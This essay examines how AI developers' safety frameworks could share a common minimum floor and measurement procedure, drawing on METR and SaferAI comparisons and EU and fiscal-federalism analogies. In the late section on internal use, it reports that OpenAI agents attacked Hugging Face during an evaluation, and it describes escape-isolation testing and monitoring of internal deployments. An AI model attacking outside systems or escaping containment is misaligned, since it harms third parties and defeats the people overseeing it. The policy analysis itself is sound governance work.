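# Harmonising safety standards across AI developers without making them identical

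## What does it mean to harmonise safety standards without making them identical?

Harmonising AI safety standards means getting the companies that build the most capable AI systems to accept one set of requirements, while letting each company meet them in its own way. At present, no single authority has power over all of these companies, and each sets its own rules for which dangerous abilities to test a new model for, how to respond to alarming results, and on what terms people can use the model.

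OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, both check whether a new model could help people carry out cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their rules. A model reaches OpenAI's first threshold when it removes the bottlenecks that hold back large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Google DeepMind's when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The two rules describe roughly the same harm, but the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI asks what the model can do, while Google DeepMind must also estimate how much damage would follow. Outsiders have trouble checking either company's conclusion, since companies often rely on internal tests.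 Even so, both companies have published thresholds for severe risks, as they promised to do in the public pledge they both signed in Seoul in May 2024.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so the group changes as the field advances. The companies that signed in Seoul similarly defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines it by danger instead, as highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Today the two definitions probably cover much the same companies. They could differ, because a cheap model less capable than the leading ones may still be able to help someone make a weapon, and only the definition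 by danger would include it.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger action, and what action follows. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as risks that a framework should cover, and says there is no broad consensus on which others to add.

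The framework contains capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict release or stop. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development. A developer may have to act before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

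A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. For the weapons threshold just described, Anthropic relies on classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for vetted users who need the screened material, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the screening, and security controls. How much these safeguards must reduce the risk depends on the release condition, meaning the terms on which people can use the model. A developer can keep the model inside the company, open it to vetted users or the public, or release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download. The same ability carries a different risk under each condition. For example, anyone who has the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers.

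Developers have to turn a written capability threshold into a test before they can tell whether a model crosses it. METR, a research nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, gives an example in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). To assess the biological risk of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Such results depend on how thoroughly testers try to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's history that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer, though it thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result. A shared standard therefore needs a measurement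 procedure, meaning the fixed tasks, tools, computing budget, number of trials and scoring rule by which developers test a capability. Without one, two developers with identically worded thresholds could test for them differently and disagree about which models cross them.

### Floors, ceilings and mutual recognition

If standards were identical, every developer would run the same tests, act at the same thresholds and install the same safeguards. This would make developers easy to compare, but it would also spread every mistake across the industry, because a trick that defeated one company's safeguards would defeat everyone's.

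Developers' safety rules can also become similar without any agreement between them. Anthropic describes its first policy as an example that might inspire other companies, and several later frameworks share its basic design of thresholds tied to safeguards. Because this kind of convergence binds no one, it can reverse. Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a danger but deferred setting an exact threshold. As Anterola and colleagues note, the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without setting one. Anthropic still runs cyber tests, but its policy no longer commits it to tying the results to safeguards. It did not need any other developer's consent to make this change.

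Harmonisation involves parties accepting a common rule, and European Union law distinguishes two strengths of harmonisation. Under minimum harmonisation, member states must meet the common rule but may go further. The Working Time Directive of 2003, for example, entitles workers in every member state to at least four weeks of paid annual leave, and France is free to give its workers five. Under maximum harmonisation, member states must meet the common rule and may not go further, even to protect people better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 works this way. Belgium had a law that banned, with some exceptions, offers that tied one product to another. A breakdown service used this law to challenge the oil company Total, which was giving drivers free breakdown cover when they filled their tanks. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that Belgium could not keep its general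 ban, because the directive already listed the practices that states may forbid in all circumstances, and tied offers were not on the list.

A ceiling on safety standards is attractive because it lets a firm sell everywhere under one set of rules. But it seems a poor choice for dangerous AI capabilities, at least while so little is known about the risks, because it would stop a cautious developer or country from acting earlier than the rest.

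Under mutual recognition, parties keep their different rules but agree to accept each other's rules or test results as good enough. The classic European case, from 1979, concerned cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur that an importer could not sell in Germany because it contained less alcohol than German law required of fruit liqueurs. The Court of Justice decided that Germany had to admit a drink lawfully made and sold in France unless it had a pressing public reason, such as health, to refuse. Both countries could go on making liqueur by their own rules. If governments treated AI the same way, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep their present cyber rules, and a regulator would accept a pass under either. This takes a good deal of trust, because if one test is laxer than the other, the laxer one counts everywhere. The parties would therefore first want to agree on the minimum that any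 test must show.

Anterola and colleagues define harmonisation as "a common minimum floor together with a shared measurement procedure". Their proposal lets any company adopt stricter thresholds, which require safeguards earlier, while a model is still fairly weak. A developer that waits until its model is stronger than the common threshold allows falls below the floor.

The floor in this definition leaves developers more freedom than the measurement procedure does, because it is minimum harmonisation in the European sense. The procedure has to be much closer to uniform. If a company changed the tasks or the scoring, even to make the test harder, nobody could compare its result with the others, though it could still run extra tests. The procedure must also fix the baseline for comparison. For biological weapons, METR's excerpts show that OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available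 in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These baselines may give different answers for the same model.

Anterola and colleagues say their version would let outsiders compare and audit thresholds now, but enforcement would have to wait for an oversight body with the power to audit and impose consequences. They find the evidence good enough for a provisional floor in some areas of risk but too thin in others.

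### From the first framework to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024.

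On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, co-hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, announced that sixteen companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is voluntary, and it pairs nearly every promise with something each company may decide for itself.

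| What the companies promised | What each company may decide |
|---|---|
| To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it chose them | Which risks count as severe, and whether a threshold rests on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting of use |
| To assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Which tests to run, and when to consider results from outside evaluators |
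| Not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds | Which mitigations to use, and when they are sufficient |
| To report publicly on how it carries out these promises | What to withhold because publication would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| To explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Whether outsiders take part at all |

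The first row shows how OpenAI and Google DeepMind can both keep the promise. One bases its cyber threshold on capability and the other on expected harm, and the text permits either. The companies added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but didn't specify who should be able to do so. A company can therefore comply by judging its own model with private tests, though an outsider may learn little from the result.

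Some who welcomed the announcement saw the gap. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that thresholds "need to be interoperable". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards. At the time, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary written quickly from public information, credited only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with having any thresholds.

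Companies then published frameworks faster than they agreed on what the frameworks should contain. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists six companies that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some developers now keep a second document to address legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

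### Why the developers want a common core

A careful developer cannot protect the public alone. Someone blocked by one company's safeguards can try another company's model, so the public's protection depends heavily on the weakest widely available system. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, that its measures will effectively reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Competition makes the problem worse because safeguards take time and money, and when one company acts later or checks less, the others come under pressure to do the same.

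Anthropic calls this "a collective action problem" and rebuilt its policy around the problem in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do useful safety research. It says this scenario has not happened yet. The current policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It would prefer third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. Where countries regulate, it wants them to harmonise their rules, including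 their standards of evidence, "to avoid a race to the bottom".

These statements call for some caution. The argument that safety depends on everyone is a good reason to want a common core, but it also gives developers a convenient reason to promise less until one exists. Anthropic has used it for both purposes in the same document.

Anthropic has also made a promise that applies under two conditions. The first is that it has a model capable enough to automate AI research. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If both hold, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay its own development and deployment until it can. It concedes that in many cases it will not know enough about competitors' safety to tell whether the second condition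 holds.

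## How far do the developers' safety frameworks already agree?

Most of the published frameworks cover the same topics, but their commitments on each topic vary a great deal. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks then in existence for nine elements. The twelve include those of Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and the chip-maker NVIDIA.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
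|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability (plans for internal and outside oversight) | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
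| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that aim to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA account for 13 of the 19 gaps. The leading developers would nearly have a common core if it only had to be a list of topics.

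A shared heading is weak evidence of a shared requirement, though, because a count like this treats a vague intention the same as a firm rule. Under accountability, for example, METR counts any framework whose developer intends to set up internal and outside oversight, so a company that hopes to consult outsiders one day counts the same as one that has already given them access.

Companies' capability thresholds also differ. Amazon sets one threshold for each danger and OpenAI sets two, while Microsoft sorts models into four levels from low to critical. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI removed the specific capability thresholds of its draft from the final version, and that its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final version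 still contains numerical thresholds and metrics, which xAI says it "may utilize".

Companies can also differ in how they decide that they have reached a threshold. METR describes developers comparing test results with their thresholds. In November 2026, however, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, although no model had passed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true, but a competitor that tests only finished models would not have reported meeting the threshold.

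### Which risks the frameworks cover

The developers come closest to agreement on which dangers a framework should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the frameworks of the Forum's six members at the time: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds an emerging consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes models that pursue aims of their own against human intentions and models that rapidly improve themselves.

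This consensus is partial, since the Forum says only that every member covers at least two of the three areas. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but has no category for autonomous behaviour. Coverage varies more among the twelve companies in METR's comparison. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation as a risk, but most of the others do not. Cohere concentrates on different harms, including malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. It explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research on how likely these are to cause real harm still immature.

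According to the Forum, a risk belongs in a framework if AI makes the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it would arrive too fast to correct or be impossible to reverse. OpenAI and Meta each publish similar criteria. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement based on its criteria, but Meta does not, and Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains why the categories it leaves out fail its criteria. Agreeing on criteria evidently does not settle which risks a common core should include.

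The Forum's members also share a two-step procedure. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then asks whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. They disagree about what to compare a model's risk with. When the Forum surveyed them, Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023 for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards. Microsoft compared a model with the tools available at the time, including models whose weights anyone can download, and Meta included other companies' frontier models in its comparison.

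Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a growing danger. If ten companies in turn release models that each make an attack slightly easier, every release adds little to the risk, but the tenth model may add a great deal compared with the tools of 2023. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also sees that a company may find a fixed baseline hard to keep to when its competitors accept more risk, and several members reserve the right to adjust their safeguards to what others do. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open and says that common practice across the industry would help. This is a significant gap for an association of the leading developers to concede, because without an agreed baseline, companies that accept the same rule could let the danger it permits grow from year to year.

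### How much the frameworks promise

METR's count shows whether an element is present. Stelling and colleagues, a team at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how fully each framework covers it. They derived 65 weighted criteria from established principles of risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve frameworks on each. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

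The overall scores are low. Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median is 18%. The six companies that have all nine of METR's elements score between 18% and 34%, so a framework can cover every expected topic and still give little detail on most of the criteria.

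Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of an imagined company that copies the highest-scoring provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks, using the same weights. It would copy Anthropic on naming a senior executive responsible for risk (75%), for instance, and Meta on modelling how a danger could lead to harm (41%). It would score 54% overall, three times the median.

This is encouraging for a common core, up to a point. Every provision behind the 54% already appears in at least one developer's published framework, so a competitor would struggle to argue that no company could make such a promise. It could still argue that a provision suits another company's structure better than its own, and no company has tried to follow all the provisions at once.

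Even the imagined company would fall 46 points short of the full standard, because the existing frameworks offer very little to copy on some criteria. No framework scores above 10% on finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. All of them score below 25% on stating how much risk the company will accept, since they tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. On the danger that people lose control of a model, the companies mostly describe research they hope to do. A core assembled from the best existing provisions would have the same gaps.

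A core containing only what all twelve companies already promise would be much weaker still, scoring at most 8%. On each criterion it could promise no more than the least demanding framework does, and Cohere's framework scores 8% overall. Restricting the group to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would raise this limit only to 16%, xAI's score. A strong core would therefore require most developers to promise more than they do now.

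A typical company could gain more by copying others on some subjects than on others. Stelling and colleagues weight four dimensions equally and give the median and best-practice scores for each.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best existing provisions combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who oversees them, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% | 55 |
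| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting acceptable levels of risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Governance has by far the largest gap. Companies in other industries have appointed risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and AI developers can do the same without any scientific advance. Yet eight of the twelve frameworks do not mention a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven score zero on internal audit. Risk analysis has the smallest gap because even the best provisions are poor, so developers probably need to invent methods before they can share them.

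These scores measure companies' documents and are weak evidence of their conduct. A careless company can score higher than a careful one that writes little down, because promises count even if the company doesn't keep them. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the public document that normally reports them. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

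Some of the results depend on the authors' judgement. Two researchers gave the first scores, two others checked them for consistency, and the team published its reasons for every score so that readers can disagree. Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard of AI companies, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it considers more than the frameworks. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. The scores are low partly because the authors set a demanding benchmark as something to aspire to. I would put more weight on the large gaps between median and best practice than on a difference of one or two points between companies.

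### How the frameworks compare with international standards

In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led a comparison of the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with risk-management standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), chiefly the general standard ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. The resulting memo has three co-authors from SaferAI, so it is not fully independent of the scoring study.

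Under both the frameworks and the standards, an organisation should assign responsibility for risk, assess the risks, reduce them, communicate the results and revise its approach. The frameworks go further in some respects. Anthropic and Microsoft run lighter tests first, then a deeper assessment if the results warrant it, a sequence that general standards rarely describe. Several frameworks also provide for incident reporting, which ISO 31000 does not explicitly address.

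The main disagreement is over what a threshold means. Risk-management standards define risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In aviation, for example, the acceptable rate is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI developers mostly describe an alarming ability without estimating how often it would lead to harm or how much harm it would cause. As a result, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks represents as much risk as its High level for biological weapons, let alone whether either matches a level at another company.

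The frameworks also leave out much of the reasoning that leads from test results to a decision. Developers may run several tests, consult experts and model possible attacks, but they seldom explain how they combine the results when these conflict. Comparisons with earlier models raise a similar problem. Under the ISO standard for medical devices, a manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could create hazards. Meta uses comparable models to choose which tests to run, and Anthropic's 2025 policy made a full assessment depend on whether a new model was notably more capable than earlier ones. According to the memo, it is unclear whether the developers examine the differences between models with the same care.

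Adopting the ISO standards would not by itself make the frameworks comparable. ISO 31000 does not prescribe a technique for analysing risk, so two developers could both follow it and run different tests. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, and it wrote the existing AI standard before general-purpose models became common. The memo therefore recommends combining the discipline of the standards with the frameworks' specific thresholds and tests.

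### The leading frameworks in late 2026

Several of these documents have changed since the comparisons. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July, when it issued version 3.4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was last published in full in April 2025. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI still used the framework's existing threshold on 1 September, when it declared Astra its first model with Critical cyber abilities in *Path to Astra*.

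The table below uses these versions for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the practices both companies described later in 2026. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on descriptions of their frameworks by METR, SaferAI and the Oxford-led team in late 2025.

| Developer | Risk domains | Who decides | Outside review | Models still inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misaligned models | Responsible Scaling Officer with the chief executive, under the 2025 policy | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Review before internal deployment; monitoring of internal use |
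| OpenAI (April 2025, with 2026 practices) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Safety Advisory Group reviews; a board committee oversees | Third-party evaluations and stress tests | Safety review before internal deployment; monitoring of all internal use with tools |
| Google DeepMind (late 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | AGI Safety Council | General plans for outside oversight | Conditions for halting development |
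| Meta (late 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | No executive risk officer named | Outside experts help to identify risks | Development stops if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| xAI (late 2025) | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | No executive risk officer named | General plans for outside oversight | No conditions for halting development |

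The five companies agree most on chemical and biological weapons. They agree less on who has the final say, partly because they are structured differently. According to the Oxford-led memo, frontier AI is the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google and Meta develop it inside much larger businesses. A common core could hardly require all of them to have the same committee, but it could require each to name someone accountable for the decision.

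The 2026 revisions also make the older scores less reliable. SaferAI's 34% score was for Anthropic's May 2025 policy. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's unilateral commitment but introduced reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. On SaferAI's criteria, the first change would probably lower the score and the second would probably raise it.

When a developer has two documents, a comparison also depends on which one the reader picks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation and loss of control among its risks, but neither is a tracked category in the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, who calls this framework weaker than the company's main policy and says it contains no binding provisions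 on internal deployment.

Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape the isolation. It also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which suggests roughly how much computing a competitor would save by skipping it. OpenAI described these practices in a company post, and it is unclear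 how many will become commitments in the rewritten framework.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly includes a review before internal deployment and describes in detail how the company monitors internal use. Both companies therefore now treat release to their own staff as a decision that needs its own safety check, even though their frameworks started from different lists of risks.

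Outside review varies just as much in practice. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic separately invited METR to study how fast its research was advancing, and gave it staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR reached its conclusions with complete independence. He also said the company had redacted much of the published report, for commercial reasons and to avoid showing competitors how to speed up, and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

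## What belongs in the common core, and what can be left to each developer?

Governments face a similar choice when they decide which services to run nationally and which to leave to towns and regions. The economist Wallace Oates gave the best-known answer, the decentralisation theorem, in 1972. As Koethenbuerger explains in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007), it holds that local governments should make their own choices when central provision saves no money and no locality's choice affects people elsewhere.

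Suppose one town wants many parks and another wants few. A national government that gives both towns the same number will disappoint both. If each town decides for itself, each gets what it wants, and nobody outside is worse off.

The last condition matters most for AI. A spillover is a cost or benefit that one community's choice brings to its neighbours. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) explain in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* that a town deciding alone provides too little because it ignores what its neighbours would gain. They also describe a model by Besley and Coate in which local choice is better when spillovers are weak and central choice is better when they are strong. Koethenbuerger found that a small increase in spillovers can sometimes add to the advantage of local choice, but only where local choice was already better, so the general conclusion holds.

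A developer choosing its safeguards is roughly like a town deciding how thoroughly to clean the waste water it puts into a river, because most victims of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would not be customers of the company whose model helped to cause it. Since severe risks have such strong spillovers, the theorem does not support letting each company choose its own level of protection against them. It gives more support for letting each company arrange its own committees. The analogy is loose, since Oates's local governments try to serve their residents while a company answers to its owners, but this difference further weakens the case for leaving companies alone.

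Even strong spillovers do not require identical rules. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) compares three kinds of pollution. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a central authority should set the limit. The quality of drinking water affects almost only the people who drink it, so their community can set the standard. Most pollution, such as acid rain or waste in a river, harms both the place it comes from and some other places. Oates thinks this third kind often needs central action, but points out that the best level of environmental quality will generally differ from place to place.

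### Four tests for placing a requirement

Oates's reasoning suggests four questions to ask about any requirement that someone proposes for the common core.

The spillover condition is whether failure at one developer harms others. If it does, a developer deciding alone will tend to do too little, so the requirement is a strong candidate for the common core.

**Must results be comparable?** Some rules are useful mainly because everyone follows the same one. Oates gives the example of car exhausts, where manufacturers would face large costs if they had to build a different version of each car for each of the fifty states. He adds that two standards might still be worth having, as when California set a stricter one than the rest of the country. In AI, the main problem with differing standards is that nobody can tell whether two companies' results mean the same thing.

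A requirement whose costs or effects vary widely should leave room for local variation. Oates describes a study of American drinking-water rules for certain radioactive contaminants, which cost far more per household to treat in small water systems than in large ones. Under a uniform standard, households on the smallest systems lost $650 or more a year, and benefits exceeded costs only for the largest category of systems.

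When the best method is still unknown, letting people try different methods produces knowledge that a uniform rule would prevent. In an example of what economists call laboratory federalism, American states experimented with tradable pollution permits in the 1970s and 1980s. Oates doubts that the country would have adopted its national sulphur trading system in 1990 without that experience.

The reasons for and against a common rule can conflict. One developer's safeguards against misuse strongly affect others, so there is a case for a common rule, but the best methods are still unknown, which makes it hard to justify prescribing one. Often the common core can set the required result and let each developer choose how to achieve it.

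Applied to the main layers of a safety framework, the tests give roughly the following division.

| Layer | What the core fixes | What each developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Names and definitions for levels of danger and release conditions | Its internal names, if it publishes a translation |
| Risk domains | A short list that everyone tests for | Which further risks to track |
| Capability thresholds | The latest point at which safeguards must start | Whether to start earlier |
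| Measurement procedure | Tasks, tools, computing budget, trials and scoring | Which extra tests to run |
| Safeguard outcomes | How low the remaining risk must be | Whether to aim lower |
| Safeguard methods | Usually nothing | Classifiers, identity checks, monitoring and so on |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, who must hear of it and how soon | How to investigate and what else to publish |
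| Internal decision-making | A named person who answers for the decision | Committees, reporting lines and the order of reviews |

Vocabulary is the easiest layer to harmonise because no company's business depends on it. At present, developers can use the same word to mean different things. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and OpenAI calls the higher of its two levels Critical. But Anterola and colleagues match Google DeepMind's cyber threshold with OpenAI's lower level, High, and find no Google DeepMind equivalent of OpenAI's Critical. A minister who hears that models from both companies have reached a "critical" level could easily conclude that they are equally dangerous.

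The common core can start with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, the risk domains where developers' standards already overlap. A company that makes only coding assistants might object to testing for biological weapons, but it could run the common test once, show that its model poses no such risk, and do no more until the model changes substantially. Manipulation is harder to place because developers do not agree on tracking it, although it could clearly harm people outside the developer's control. It seems reasonable to leave manipulation to each developer for now, provided that it can be added to the core once there is a test that others can repeat.

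A capability threshold easily passes the spillover test, so it belongs in the common core. It should be a floor, so that a cautious developer is free to act before reaching it. Deriving a shared threshold takes some work because developers' frameworks define danger differently. The measurement procedure also belongs in the core, so that results can be compared across developers. Internal decision-making can mostly be left to each developer, because Google and Anthropic have different structures and outsiders lose little from the difference.

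The division between safeguard outcomes and safeguard methods resembles a distinction in environmental law. An ambient standard limits how dirty the air in a place may become, an emissions standard limits what each factory puts out, and a technology standard specifies which equipment each factory must install. Oates notes that whether a place meets an ambient standard depends partly on polluters elsewhere. An AI developer would have the same problem if the core made it answerable for the total risk from AI, which depends partly on its competitors. A technology standard would have a different fault, since it would commit every company to today's classifiers. The emissions standard is the closest model for the core, which would limit the risk that each developer's own models add. That limit would need a fixed baseline to prevent risk creep.

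Outcomes are also the layer that outsiders are currently least able to assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessment of AI companies, observes that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. They generally require a company to have some kind of safety and security policy, but jurisdictions differ on whether it must be detailed. An auditor can then check that a company follows its policy but has no common standard for judging whether the policy is good enough.

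### Why the core can be a rule and not a level

The decentralisation theorem compares local choice with a central government that can only impose the same policy everywhere. Koethenbuerger points out that the argument implicitly assumes this limit on central government. An invented example shows how much the theorem's conclusion depends on that assumption.

Suppose an all-knowing observer could score three developers' safeguards from 0 to 10. The best level for society weighs the harm prevented against the cost of the safeguards. It is 4 for Developer A, which has a modest model with few users, 8 for Developer B, which has a powerful model open to the public, and 9 for Developer C, whose model is even more dangerous. Left alone, A chooses 2, B chooses 4 and C, which is conscientious, chooses 9. The loss to society from each developer is the square of the distance between its actual level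 and its best level, so too much protection counts as a loss as well as too little, and one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

| Arrangement | Level at A (best 4) | Level at B (best 8) | Level at C (best 9) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 + 16 + 0 = 20 |
| Uniform level of 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 |
| Floor of 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 |
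| Rule that scales with risk | 4 | 8 | 9 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

The uniform level barely improves on having no rule, because lowering C from 9 to 6 cancels most of the gain at B. The best uniform level, 7, does only a little better, with a loss of 14. The floor does much better because C can stay at 9. The best possible floor here is 6. Some loss remains because 6 is too high for A and too low for B, and moving the floor in either direction would help one and hurt the other.

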